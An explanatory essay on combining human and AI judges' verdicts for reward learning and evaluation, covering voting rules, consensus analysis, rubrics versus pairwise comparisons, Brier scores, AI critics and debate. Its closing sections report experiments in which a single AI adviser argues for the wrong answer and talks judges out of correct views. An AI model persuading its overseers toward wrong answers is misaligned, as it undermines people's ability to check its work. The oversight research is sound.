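Developers who keep only the majority's choice for each pair change the voting rule. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. X wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Discarding the minority's choices during data cleaning can therefore change which story the model learns to imitate.

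*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that ordinary training also follows the majority if only one person labels each comparison. But the majority here is presumably just that person's choice. If one editor compared X with Z and preferred Z, the training would follow her choice rather than that of the 55% who preferred X.

Majority rule may not produce a winner. Suppose three editors rank stories A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two editors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff* reports that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. That can't be true for every kind of preference, because when many editors rank just three stories at random, the chance of a cycle settles at about 9%. But that chance rises with the number of stories, and a developer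 can generate as many as she likes.

One response to cycles is to let the model vary its output. Nash learning looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in more than half of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that if one response beats every other by a majority, the mixture gives it all the weight, and otherwise spreads the weight across the cycle. With the 55% and 45% split, a model trained this way would always write like X. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead aims for alignment in proportion to the population, which would presumably give the 45% some of what they like.

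*Differential Voting* (2026) sets out training methods that correspond to several classical voting rules, so a developer can now choose a rule deliberately. But she can't use any of these rules to find out whether the 45% have a different taste or have misread the story.

### Testing whether judges share one answer key

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they ask people about their culture without knowing the right answers. In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder proposed cultural consensus analysis. It uses only the pattern of agreement among people's answers to estimate how much each person knows, and it tests whether the same set of correct answers applies to everyone.

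In the simplest version, each judge knows the answer to a yes-or-no question with a fixed probability, called her competence, and otherwise guesses. Two judges always give the same answer when both know it, and match half the time when either of them guesses. It follows that:

competence of one judge × competence of the other = 2 × (proportion of matching answers) − 1

Suppose Dora and Emil agree on 74% of questions about some stories, Dora and Faye on 70%, and Emil and Faye on 65%. The products of each pair's competences are then 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Only competences of 0.8 for Dora, 0.6 for Emil and 0.5 for Faye fit all three products, so Dora gets 90% of the questions right, Emil 80% and Faye 75%. Now suppose Dora answers "yes" to a new question and the other two answer "no". If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "no" is correct is 57%. A majority vote would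 also give "no", but it wouldn't show how close the two probabilities are.

With three judges, the equations usually have a solution even if there is no shared key. Four judges are enough to test for one, because four competences must then explain six rates of agreement. Suppose Dora and Emil usually agree, and so do their colleagues Gus and Hana, but agreement between the two pairs is no better than chance. No four competences can produce that pattern, which suggests there are two keys. With more judges, analysts use a statistical method called factor analysis. They commonly follow a rule of thumb and accept a single key if the main pattern of agreement is at least three times as strong as the next and no judge has a negative competence.

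This test would help a developer decide whether to average her editors' judgments. But the answer key it finds is only what the editors believe as a group, so it misses mistakes they share and makes an editor who is right when the others are wrong look incompetent. The method also assumes that judges answer independently and that the questions are equally difficult. The first assumption is doubtful if the editors trained together, and the second if the stories vary in subtlety.

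The form of the scores limits what anyone can learn without an answer key. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when AI judges' scores are enough to rank models correctly. They assume that true scores exist and that a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes with every model. If the scores are pass or fail, and the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, then a model with more good answers also gets more passes, so the ranking is correct even though the pass rates are inaccurate.

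When judges use three or more score levels, the ranking of models can remain uncertain even with unlimited data. If a judge gives a model many middling scores, the model's answers may be middling, or the judge may often mark excellent answers as middling. Vossler and colleagues recommend stating assumptions about the judge and checking how much the ranking changes when those assumptions vary. An editor's mark out of ten contains more detail than a pass or fail, but interpreting it requires more assumptions.

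### Aggregate and personal AI judges

In their business-idea experiment, Hirota and colleagues gave an aggregate AI judge up to nine examples scored by other experts, and gave a personal judge examples scored by the expert it was meant to match. The personal judge usually did better, which could be because it learned how harshly that expert marked.

Another of their measures largely removes that explanation. It is the share of ideas in an expert's top-scoring half that the judge also put in its own top half. Uniformly harsh marking doesn't change this share, and guessing would give about 50%.

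| Criterion | Aggregate judge | Personal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| Customer need | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

The aggregate judge did no better than guessing on technical validity and market size, and the personal judge did clearly better. This suggests that each expert has a stable idea of what makes a product feasible or a market large, but that these ideas differ between experts. The aggregate judge did better on innovativeness, which experts agreed about relatively well. Examples from several experts may therefore have taught the judge their common standard better than examples from one.

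One idea was to take a patented method of customising user interfaces and apply it to medical records. The expert and the personal judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The aggregate judge gave it 4, although it described the idea in much the same way. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the pooled standard may be one that no individual expert holds.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found, on a much larger scale, that judges can describe responses similarly but reach different verdicts. They had 21 AI judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges strongly biased by the order of the responses, and comparisons on which a judge was undecided or inconsistent. For instance,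 the judges split 11 to 8 over two home-workout plans, though all of them found the same plan more specific.

The judges therefore seem to differ partly in how much weight they give to qualities they see in much the same way. Seven human raters showed a similar pattern, but on only 23 hand-picked cases. The average also hides lower agreement on some of the attributes that mattered most. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, and differences in weighting don't explain that disagreement.

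### When matching the majority means little

Researchers often defend a noisy panel by showing that each member usually agrees with the majority. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026), three undergraduates judged 50 AI-written stories on coherence, emotional realism and whether the plot reached its required ending. The average kappa between pairs of students was about 0.22. The students matched the majority verdict 75.3%, 74.7% and 87.0% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence of "a coherent aggregated signal".

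Two of these students matched the majority about as often as they would have if all three had flipped coins. Each student's own vote counts towards the majority, so she misses it only when both of the others disagree with her. With fair coins, each person would match the majority 75% of the time. The 87.0% is better than chance, and the students did agree slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.22), but the majority-match figures add almost no information beyond the kappa. If we treat 0.22 as the correlation between two students, the panel formula predicts that the average verdicts of another three students would correlate with this panel's at only about 0.46.

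This problem makes the AI judge in the same experiment look worse than it was. It matched the students' majority 83.0% of the time, which Tan and colleagues describe as within the range of the individual students. But the AI judge had no vote in that majority, so its coin-flipping baseline was 50%, compared with the students' 75%. A fairer comparison would test each student against a majority of other students.

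Tan and colleagues also had five students judge solutions to practical problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects. If five voters flipped coins, each would match the majority 69% of the time on average, or about 73% if the coins were weighted to give the same mix of majority verdicts. The students matched it 80% to 85% of the time, so here they clearly beat chance.

The relevant baseline for the AI judge is a judge that never reads the solutions. The majority called 90% of the solutions safe, 52% feasible and 22% effective, so a judge that called every solution safe, feasible and ineffective would match 73% of the majority's verdicts. The researchers' system, in which three AI agents discuss each solution, matched 85%. GPT-4o, an older model, did worse than the baseline when used on its own, matching between 65% and 67%.

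Low agreement among human annotators can also make it too easy for an AI judge to qualify as their replacement. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a judge qualifies, and the test tolerates more errors from the judge when the annotators disagree more. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed once agreement among the annotators fell below 0.1, so the paper recommends the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. The students' agreement of 0.22 is barely above that minimum. When the simulated annotators were split into a larger and a smaller group with different answers, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did, no matter how closely it matched that group's answers.

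### What it costs to keep the disagreement

*Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) suggests treating people and AI models as a panel of raters in which none has final authority, and keeping their separate verdicts when their disagreements reflect real differences in interpretation. A developer can do this in several ways, all of which require more resources than taking a majority vote.

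The easiest way to find disagreement that combining judges hides is to predict the spread of their verdicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of possible rewards for each response, using ordinary comparisons without annotators' names. They tested the models on a dataset in which some people had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When they trained on each half separately, differences between the responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for one half and 77% for the other. When they combined the halves, the figure fell to 53%, which revealed the conflict even though the training data didn't label it.

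They then used the bottom of each response's range as its reward, which penalises responses that people might strongly dislike. In one version, the reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one in 13% of cases, down from 25% with standard training, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. This caution makes sense for harmful requests, but with fiction it would penalise every story that divides its readers. A wide range could also reflect either different tastes or inconsistency.

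Modelling individuals can separate them, but it requires knowing who gave each verdict. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing only which pairs of labels came from the same person allows a partial correction. A developer could learn the average reward exactly by training a separate reward model for each type of user, but this takes a lot of compute and storage. They also found a method that skips the reward models, but it can learn only from comparisons on which all types of user agree, and they proved that no method of that kind can use the rest.

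Developers may also have to change the questions they ask annotators. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when annotators differ in ways nobody has recorded, choices between two responses are not enough and developers need preferences among three. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes training one model to infer a new person's preferences from a few examples, which is meant to keep costs down. Cao and colleagues left their AI judges unchanged and adjusted only the weights on the 87 attributes. With 256 labels from each data source, this raised agreement with the chosen standard by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points for the four judges they tested.

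A personal model of an editor's preferences reproduces her blind spots along with her taste. It also doesn't settle whose preferences should count when a chatbot writes for a stranger.

A developer can answer that question openly by choosing a jury. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, the selection of a representative panel by lot. In its rankings of five versions of a language model, the version trained on a selected panel came first, and the fitted scores imply that it would beat the version trained on all the available raters about 61% of the time. This is encouraging, but the rankings are also pooled verdicts, and different rankers might have preferred the version trained on a different jury.

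Selecting a jury also discards verdicts, which makes the average less stable. If a developer cut a panel of 20 wine judges to six, its expected correlation with a separate panel of the same size would fall from 0.91 to 0.76. The smaller panel would be worth using only if those six judges came closer to the standard she wanted, and she could not determine that from how well they agreed with one another.

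## How the form of the question changes the verdict

A developer can ask her judges to score the stories with a rubric or to compare them in pairs. With a rubric, judges score each story on a list of criteria and add up the scores. The same judges may rank the same stories differently under the two methods, because the methods rest on different assumptions about quality.

### What each method assumes

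Suppose a rubric allows up to five points for a story's voice and five for its ending. One story has a brilliant voice but hardly any ending, and gets 5 and 1. Another is decent at both, and gets 3 and 3. Both total 6. Three editors might all agree with these marks, yet the one who wants a resolved plot would publish the second story, and the two who care most about voice would publish the first. Whoever wrote the rubric decided in advance which qualities count and how much of one makes up for a lack of another.

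A comparison leaves that decision to the judge. It also removes differences in severity. Ada and Cora, whose scores always differed by two points, would pick the same winner from each of the 15 pairs of their six stories. Judges may also find comparing easier. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone observed that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they put a value on one alone. But a comparison doesn't show why the winner won or whether it is any good, and comparing 15 pairs can take longer than scoring six stories.

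Even the wording of a comparison can matter. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that when an option had both striking strengths and weaknesses, people could be more likely to pick it both when asked which option to choose and when asked which to reject. A close replication in 2021 failed to reproduce some of the results. Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, reply that several details in the original problems no longer strike people as good or bad the way they once did, and that the effect returned when they updated the problems. If so, editors comparing two stories might pick the more divisive one both when asked which to publish and when asked which to cut.

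### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys used both methods on the same 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause or drafting questions for a first meeting with a client. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents. Its instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to the same level: "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Legal experts wrote a separate rubric for each task, and other legal experts reviewed it.

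The 51 attorneys had between 3 and 35 years of experience. For each task, an attorney received one document at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs. The attorneys alternated between the two methods, so nobody judged the same task both ways. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons, which the researchers checked against the intended order.

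| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Pairs of levels in the intended order after pooling | 91% | 57% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when a method puts the three levels in the intended order and −1 when it reverses them. The gap between 0.908 and 0.150 is much wider than the gap between single judgments, mostly because pooling the attorneys' judgments helps the comparisons. About 17 attorneys compared each pair of levels on each task. If each independently had a 67% chance of choosing the intended winner, the majority would choose it about 93% of the time, close to the actual 91%.

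Pooling did little to improve the rubric results. Randomly ordering the three levels for each of the 30 tasks would typically give an average rank correlation within about 0.13 of zero, so 0.150 is barely distinguishable from chance. Recruiting more attorneys might not have improved the correlation, because averaging can't reveal a difference that a rubric doesn't measure.

Comparisons were therefore much more sensitive to whatever separated the three levels. The researchers created those levels by giving one model different instructions, so the result doesn't establish that comparisons detect quality better in general.

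### What separated the three levels

An obvious difference between the documents was length, and choosing the longer one every time would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons, far more often than the attorneys did. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent documents and had Claude rewrite the weaker ones to be longer by the same margin. If the originals had 2,000 and 1,000 words, the new weaker document would have about 3,000. Twelve of the attorneys then repeated 300 of their comparisons with the new versions. They preferred the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

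The average of those two figures, 57.0%, is an estimate of how often attorneys would prefer the excellent document if length favoured neither side. On this estimate, length accounts for about two thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage over chance, and the comparisons are only about three percentage points ahead of the rubrics' 54.2%. That gap may understate the comparisons' advantage, because longer documents may earn more rubric points too, and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. A preference for the longer document also isn't necessarily a bias, since a lawyer with three times the space can cover points that the short version left out.

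The attorneys probably didn't read everything closely. The reported differences in length suggest that the three documents for a typical task totaled roughly 4,400 words, which would take 18 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. The attorneys spent about 6 minutes on three comparisons and about 14 on three rubric scores. Comparing may therefore have been faster partly because they skimmed, which would make length and layout more influential.

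The researchers' check of the levels was also somewhat circular. A transactional lawyer with over 30 years' experience reviewed the approach and found the differences realistic. The researchers then had another AI model, GPT-5.4, compare documents in pairs, and it preferred excellent to good 69 times out of 100 and good to intermediate 67 times out of 100. But when GPT-5.4 later scored documents with the rubrics, its scores matched the intended order only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. A researcher who had checked the levels with rubrics might have concluded that the instructions hadn't worked.

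GPT-5.4's scores suggest why the two methods diverged. The rubrics award points for what a document should contain and deduct them for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. From intermediate to good to excellent documents, the average points awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but the average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. According to this judge, the excellent documents contained more of what the lawyers wanted but also more mistakes or padding. A client who fears an invented citation more than a missing argument might reasonably prefer the intermediate version.

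That doesn't explain the attorneys' own rubric scores, which changed little when the researchers ignored the deductions. The problem with those scores was mostly ties. When the researchers compared documents from two levels on a single criterion, the two documents got the same points about three quarters of the time. One rubric, for a question about which form to file for a contested proxy statement, has only two criteria, and a tie is the correct result if all three documents name the right form.

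Attorneys with at least 20 years in practice were the least likely to choose the intended winner. They chose it 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. There were only seven attorneys in the senior group, and they may have been hurried or unusually impatient with long documents. Still, if experience improves legal judgment, this result casts some doubt on the intended order. AI judges chose the intended winner more often. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 89% of comparisons, which suggests that the levels differed in ways that a language model detects more easily than a lawyer does, or gives more weight to.

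### Where rubrics are more useful

A developer who learns that attorneys preferred one memo to another can't tell what to fix. With a rubric, she can see that the memo lost two points for overlooking a filing deadline, check whether it did, and challenge the score if it didn't. If she decides that deadlines matter more than style, she can change the weights and recalculate every total without going back to the attorneys. Comparisons are harder to adjust this way, especially once she has pooled them into a reward model.

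Experts spend a lot of time writing a rubric, but an AI judge can then apply it to thousands of new documents. Yang and colleagues cite research in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than models trained with reward models based on preferences. Their own experiment tested only evaluation, so it doesn't show which method would produce a better legal assistant.

A rubric also gives judges less discretion, which helps when they are prejudiced. An editor who dislikes machine-written fiction can reject it in every comparison without saying why. With a rubric, she would find it harder to deny a point for consistent names when the names are consistent. Rubrics don't fully remove the problem, because a judge's overall impression can influence her marks on individual criteria. This halo effect is presumably stronger for "convincing dialogue" than for "names the correct filing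 form".

Rubrics seem best suited to the parts of a job that experts can specify in advance. How much of a job they suit depends on how well experts can put their standards into words.

### Whether experts can state their standards

Lin and colleagues studied nine experts who scored business proposals, and asked them to describe their backgrounds, criteria and reasons for some example scores. They then tried to make a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, score proposals as each expert did. They used model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's parameters, and measured how often the model's score exactly matched the expert's.

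Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the match worse for seven of the nine experts, made no difference for one, and improved it by two percentage points for the other. On average, the match fell by about 3 points. Adding the experts' reasons as well left it about 5 points below the level with background information alone.

One explanation is that the experts couldn't fully describe what they were doing, and another is chance. If the criteria made no difference and each of the eight changes was equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would happen about 7% of the time. Some of the changes were also tiny. The percentages for the seven experts whose match worsened would fit test sets of 43 to 124 scores, and if the sets were that small, six of the seven declines came to three scores or fewer.

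The model also matched the experts poorly to begin with, agreeing with them between 20% and 39% of the time with background information alone. Averaged over different amounts of editing, its match on innovativeness was 4%, well below the 20% expected from random guessing on a five-point scale. Researchers developed model editing mainly to change facts, such as the capital of a country, and a paragraph about how to recognise a promising market is a different kind of information. A stronger model given the criteria in its instructions might have made better use of them.

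Another problem is that the experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising, or their standards may have changed in the meantime. Experts' scores might match their criteria more closely if they wrote the criteria down first and then tried to follow them. Examples of actual scores seemed more useful than descriptions of criteria. Editing the model with just one of an expert's scored proposals raised the average match from 16% to 22%, although some examples helped much more than others.

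Spangher and colleagues tested whether one AI model can pass a concept to another in words. The first model follows an instruction, such as checking whether a joke ends with a surprise, and labels a set of texts. The second model sees the texts and labels but not the instruction, and has to write an instruction that would produce the same labels. The first model then applies both instructions to new texts. If the two sets of labels match closely, the concept has been passed on successfully.

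The researchers tried this with 1,270 concepts from fields such as humour, creative writing and peer review, using 14 models of different sizes. They compared the results with those for simple rules that a computer can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. For 321 concepts, transmission reached that standard. For another 884, it was still improving as models became more capable. For the remaining 65, it levelled off below the standard, and using a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, didn't bring any of them up to it.

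These 65 concepts often depended on knowledge of a person or group, such as a community's in-jokes or a comedian's recurring persona. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of them. People agreed at least moderately on 28 of the 37 (76%) and poorly on the other nine. For example, annotators deciding whether forum posts disclosed something personal had a kappa of 0.88. Human agreement was low in 53% of cases in the larger set of criteria discussed earlier, which consists of concepts that models can already transmit or probably will be able to.

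In the human studies, nearly all the high agreement figures came from coders trained on fixed definitions, so someone had already explained the concept to them, at least partly in words. The models in this experiment had to work out a definition from labelled examples. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people share a kind of knowledge that nobody can put into words. The 76% also leaves out 28 of the 65 concepts, for which the researchers found no human study.

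Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that their transmission test can reward a wrong rule if both models apply it consistently. For example, one model might label stories for "worldbuilding" by checking whether they contain invented place names. A second model could easily discover that rule, and the concept would appear to have been transmitted. Rubrics can have the same problem, so a developer who sees AI judges apply a criterion consistently should still check some of their verdicts with the expert who wrote the criterion.

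### Giving reasons before a verdict

Judges who use a rubric have to analyse their impressions, and some older experiments suggest that this can change what they prefer. In the best known, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Trained tasters had ranked the five jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th out of 45, according to a protocol in the video journal JoVE. Before rating the jams, some students wrote why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote why they had chosen their university subject.

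*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks in the MIT Press Reader, reports that jam ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 for students who hadn't analysed their reasons and at 0.11 for those who had. At those correlations, the first group would put two jams in the same order as the experts about 69% of the time, and the second group about 54%. Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and base their ratings on that.

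In their second experiment, which is closer to scoring with a rubric, they asked 243 students to choose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Rating every attribute seemed to make the courses look more alike, perhaps because each one had something in its favour. The attorneys' rubric scores also failed to separate documents that the same group could tell apart in comparisons, though the attorneys were adding up fixed points while the students were choosing freely.

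There are two reasons to be cautious about the jam experiment. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any of them, so they may have forgotten or confused some of the tastes. In an early version, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts'. The delay may therefore partly explain the gap between the students' and experts' ratings, though five people are too few to settle this. The experiment also treats the experts' ranking as the standard, but a student who prefers the jam they ranked 32nd isn't wrong about which jam she likes.

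Attempts to extend the idea have gone badly. A theory of "unconscious thought" held that people make better complex decisions after a few minutes of distraction than after deliberation. In an early study, 60% of distracted participants chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who deliberated. The MIT Press Reader reports that many researchers couldn't reproduce this. In an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option regardless of how they had spent the time. These results undermine the broad claim that thinking harms decisions, but they don't directly test the jam result, because writing down reasons is different from deliberating for longer.

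The effect of giving reasons probably depends on the task. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that giving reasons made people's judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Presumably, checking a contract for missing clauses is closer to the analytic task, and deciding whether a story is moving is closer to the intuitive one.

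The effect of the question's form probably depends on the judge as well. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) report that analysing reasons changes people's attitudes most when they know little about the subject. In a 1996 experiment, Joseph Melcher and Jonathan Schooler found that describing a wine made untrained wine drinkers worse at recognising it later, but didn't harm people who rarely drank wine or trained experts. They attributed this to the untrained drinkers being able to taste more than they could describe, while the experts had the vocabulary to match their palates. The experiment tested recognition rather than judgements of quality, but it suggests that a rubric might harm an enthusiastic amateur's judgement more than a professional critic's.

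### Why agreement can rise under a rubric

Researchers sometimes defend a rubric by showing that judges agree more closely when they use it. The rubric may have made the judges more careful, but they may also be answering an easier question. In a study by Cao and colleagues, for example, seven people rated hand-picked cases that had divided AI judges. Pairs of raters agreed 92.8% of the time about individual attributes, such as which response was more detailed, but only 57.6% of the time about which response was better. The gap is probably narrower in ordinary cases.

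If a developer had given these raters a rubric with fixed weights, their total scores would have agreed much more closely than their overall choices did. The raters would still have disagreed about how much detail matters compared with, say, brevity, but whoever wrote the rubric would have decided that for them, and readers couldn't have seen the disagreement from the agreement figure.

The attorneys' rubric scores show that judges can agree with each other while barely distinguishing the three levels. On the 206 occasions when several attorneys scored the same document, their agreement was 0.442, which Yang and colleagues call moderate. There is no equivalent figure for comparisons, because attorneys almost never saw the same pair of documents. Two attorneys comparing the same two levels favoured the same one 55.3% of the time, about what would happen if each independently had a 67% chance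 of choosing the intended winner.

Even if editors applied a narrow rubric in perfect agreement, it could be less accurate than a small panel of editors who often disagree. Suppose that half of the variance in what editors value in common comes from qualities a rubric can list, and the other half from unrelated qualities it can't. The rubric totals would then correlate with the editors' shared standard at 0.71. If editors giving overall scores agreed with one another only as much as wine judges do, at 0.34, a single editor's scores would correlate with that standard at 0.58, the average of two editors' scores at 0.71, and the average of six at 0.87.

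The advantage would shift towards the rubric if it covered more of what editors value, or if their overall scores reflected a shared prejudice. A developer can get some idea of how much her rubric misses by waiting until the editors have forgotten the totals, then having them compare some of the stories they scored. If they often prefer the story with the lower total, and do so again when asked a second time, the rubric omits or underweights something they care about.

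## What critiques and debates do when the right answer is known

A developer can also leave the question as it is and help the judge answer it, usually by giving her an AI-written account of an output's faults or merits to read first. If an editor reads a critique and raises a story's score from 5 to 8, she may have noticed something she had missed, or a fluent argument may have swayed her. The score is the same either way. When a question has a known answer, researchers can tell the two apart by measuring judges' accuracy separately from their confidence.

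### The Brier score

Suppose a judge checks ten AI answers, gets six verdicts right, and says each time that she is 60% sure. The Brier score measures how far her confidence was from the outcomes, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is the average of the squared differences. Her six right verdicts give (0.6 − 1)², or 0.16 each, and her four wrong ones give (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36 each, so her score is 0.24.

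Now suppose she reads an AI critique of each answer first. She again gets six verdicts right, but says she is 90% sure of each one. Each right verdict now scores 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, for an average of 0.33. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Her verdicts are as accurate as before, but her confidence would now mislead a developer who used it to decide which verdicts to rely on.

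If a judge states the same confidence every time, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + (confidence − accuracy)²

The second part is the penalty for being too sure or not sure enough, which was 0 before the critiques and 0.09 afterwards. A judge can also improve her score by knowing which of her verdicts are less likely to be right. If she was 70% confident in half of them and 50% confident in the rest, and was right that often in each half, her accuracy would still be 60% but her score would be 0.23.

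In many experiments, people rate their confidence from 0 to 100, but they don't always treat the rating as a probability. If the rating were a probability, someone who was 30% sure of her choice between two answers should have chosen the other one. Changes in confidence are therefore easier to interpret than the exact rating.

### More material and more talk

Psychologists knew long before AI critiques that help can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave 32 judges, eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students, the life history of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him. Each question had five options, so guessing would have given 20% accuracy. From the first instalment to the last, the judges' accuracy rose from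 26% to 28%, while their average confidence rose from 33% to 53%.

In *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality*, Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez (1995) asked people to predict sports results, discuss their choices with someone else, and then decide again alone. The discussions made people more confident but no more accurate. In other tasks, participants often kept their original choice even when everyone they had talked to disagreed with it.

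Heath and Gonzalez suggest that people use conversations to build a case for what they already think. In another experiment, people also became more confident after building such a case on their own. If they are right, a judge who questions an AI assistant may become more confident in her first impression whatever the assistant tells her.

### Critics that look for flaws

An AI critic could be more useful than a conversation partner if it points out things the judge would miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they had overlooked. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

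OpenAI applied the idea to computer code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs. It found more bugs than individual people did, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. A longer list of criticisms is therefore not always better, because the judge still has to work out which ones are true.

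In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which parts of an AI's work are worth showing to a judge. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users, compared with 75.1% for individual raters recruited online.

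The AI fact-checker's confidence predicted its errors fairly well. It produced up to 50 verdicts on each sentence, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share that agreed. On the 280 hard cases, where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those cases to people and the others to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

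The researchers then tried nine forms of help on the hard cases. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% when they saw the AI's search results and quoted evidence. None of the other forms was reliably better than no help, including the AI's verdict with its confidence score and a short debate in which raters saw two complete write-ups with opposite verdicts.

The AI's mistakes help explain this result. Raters who saw its reasoning and verdict reached about 85% accuracy when the verdict was right, well above the 71.3% of unaided raters, but they did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on two in five of the hard cases, so the losses cancelled most of the gains. Seeing only the evidence raised raters' accuracy to 79.3% when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

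If the nine comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one result as strong as the one for evidence almost one time in five. A second round, in which evidence-assisted raters voted on each hard case, gives that result some support. Combining their verdicts with the AI's raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But some of these raters had taken part before, so practice may have contributed.

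By the third round, practice had raised unaided raters' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Seeing the evidence no longer helped them, presumably because they had learned to find it themselves. Seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence score now made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could easily keep using it long after it has begun to make them less accurate.

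### One adviser or two

A critic that argues for a side may be both more persuasive and more dangerous than a list of sources. Researchers study this by comparing debate, in which two AI advisers argue for opposite answers, with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, the single adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views of COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. These participants judged factual claims about the disease, such as whether cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources advised the participants, who could question them over three rounds.

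Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Their final Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser. Only the debate score was better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Debate's advantage in accuracy was 15 points among people with mainstream views. Among sceptics it was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

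Single advisers had large effects in both directions that the average doesn't show. The table gives how often judges were right at the end of a session, depending on their initial view and what the adviser argued for.

| | Judge right at first | Judge wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argues for the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser argues for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

A wrong adviser talked half of the judges who had been right out of their answer, while a right adviser won over three quarters of those who had been mistaken, so advisers had some advantage when they were right. Judges ended up right 84% of the time with a right adviser and 37% with a wrong one.

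The comparison depends heavily on the adviser being wrong half the time. If judges always reacted as they did here, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would bring them to 70% accuracy, the same as debate. One who was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 79%, which is better than debate but worse than the 90% they would get by accepting whatever the adviser said.

The experiment tests what happens when nobody can assume that the adviser is honest or well informed, which is the situation scalable oversight is meant for. A developer checking answers beyond her own ability doesn't know whether her adviser is right 90% of the time or 50%. So the experiment doesn't show that debate is better than advice from a good AI system.

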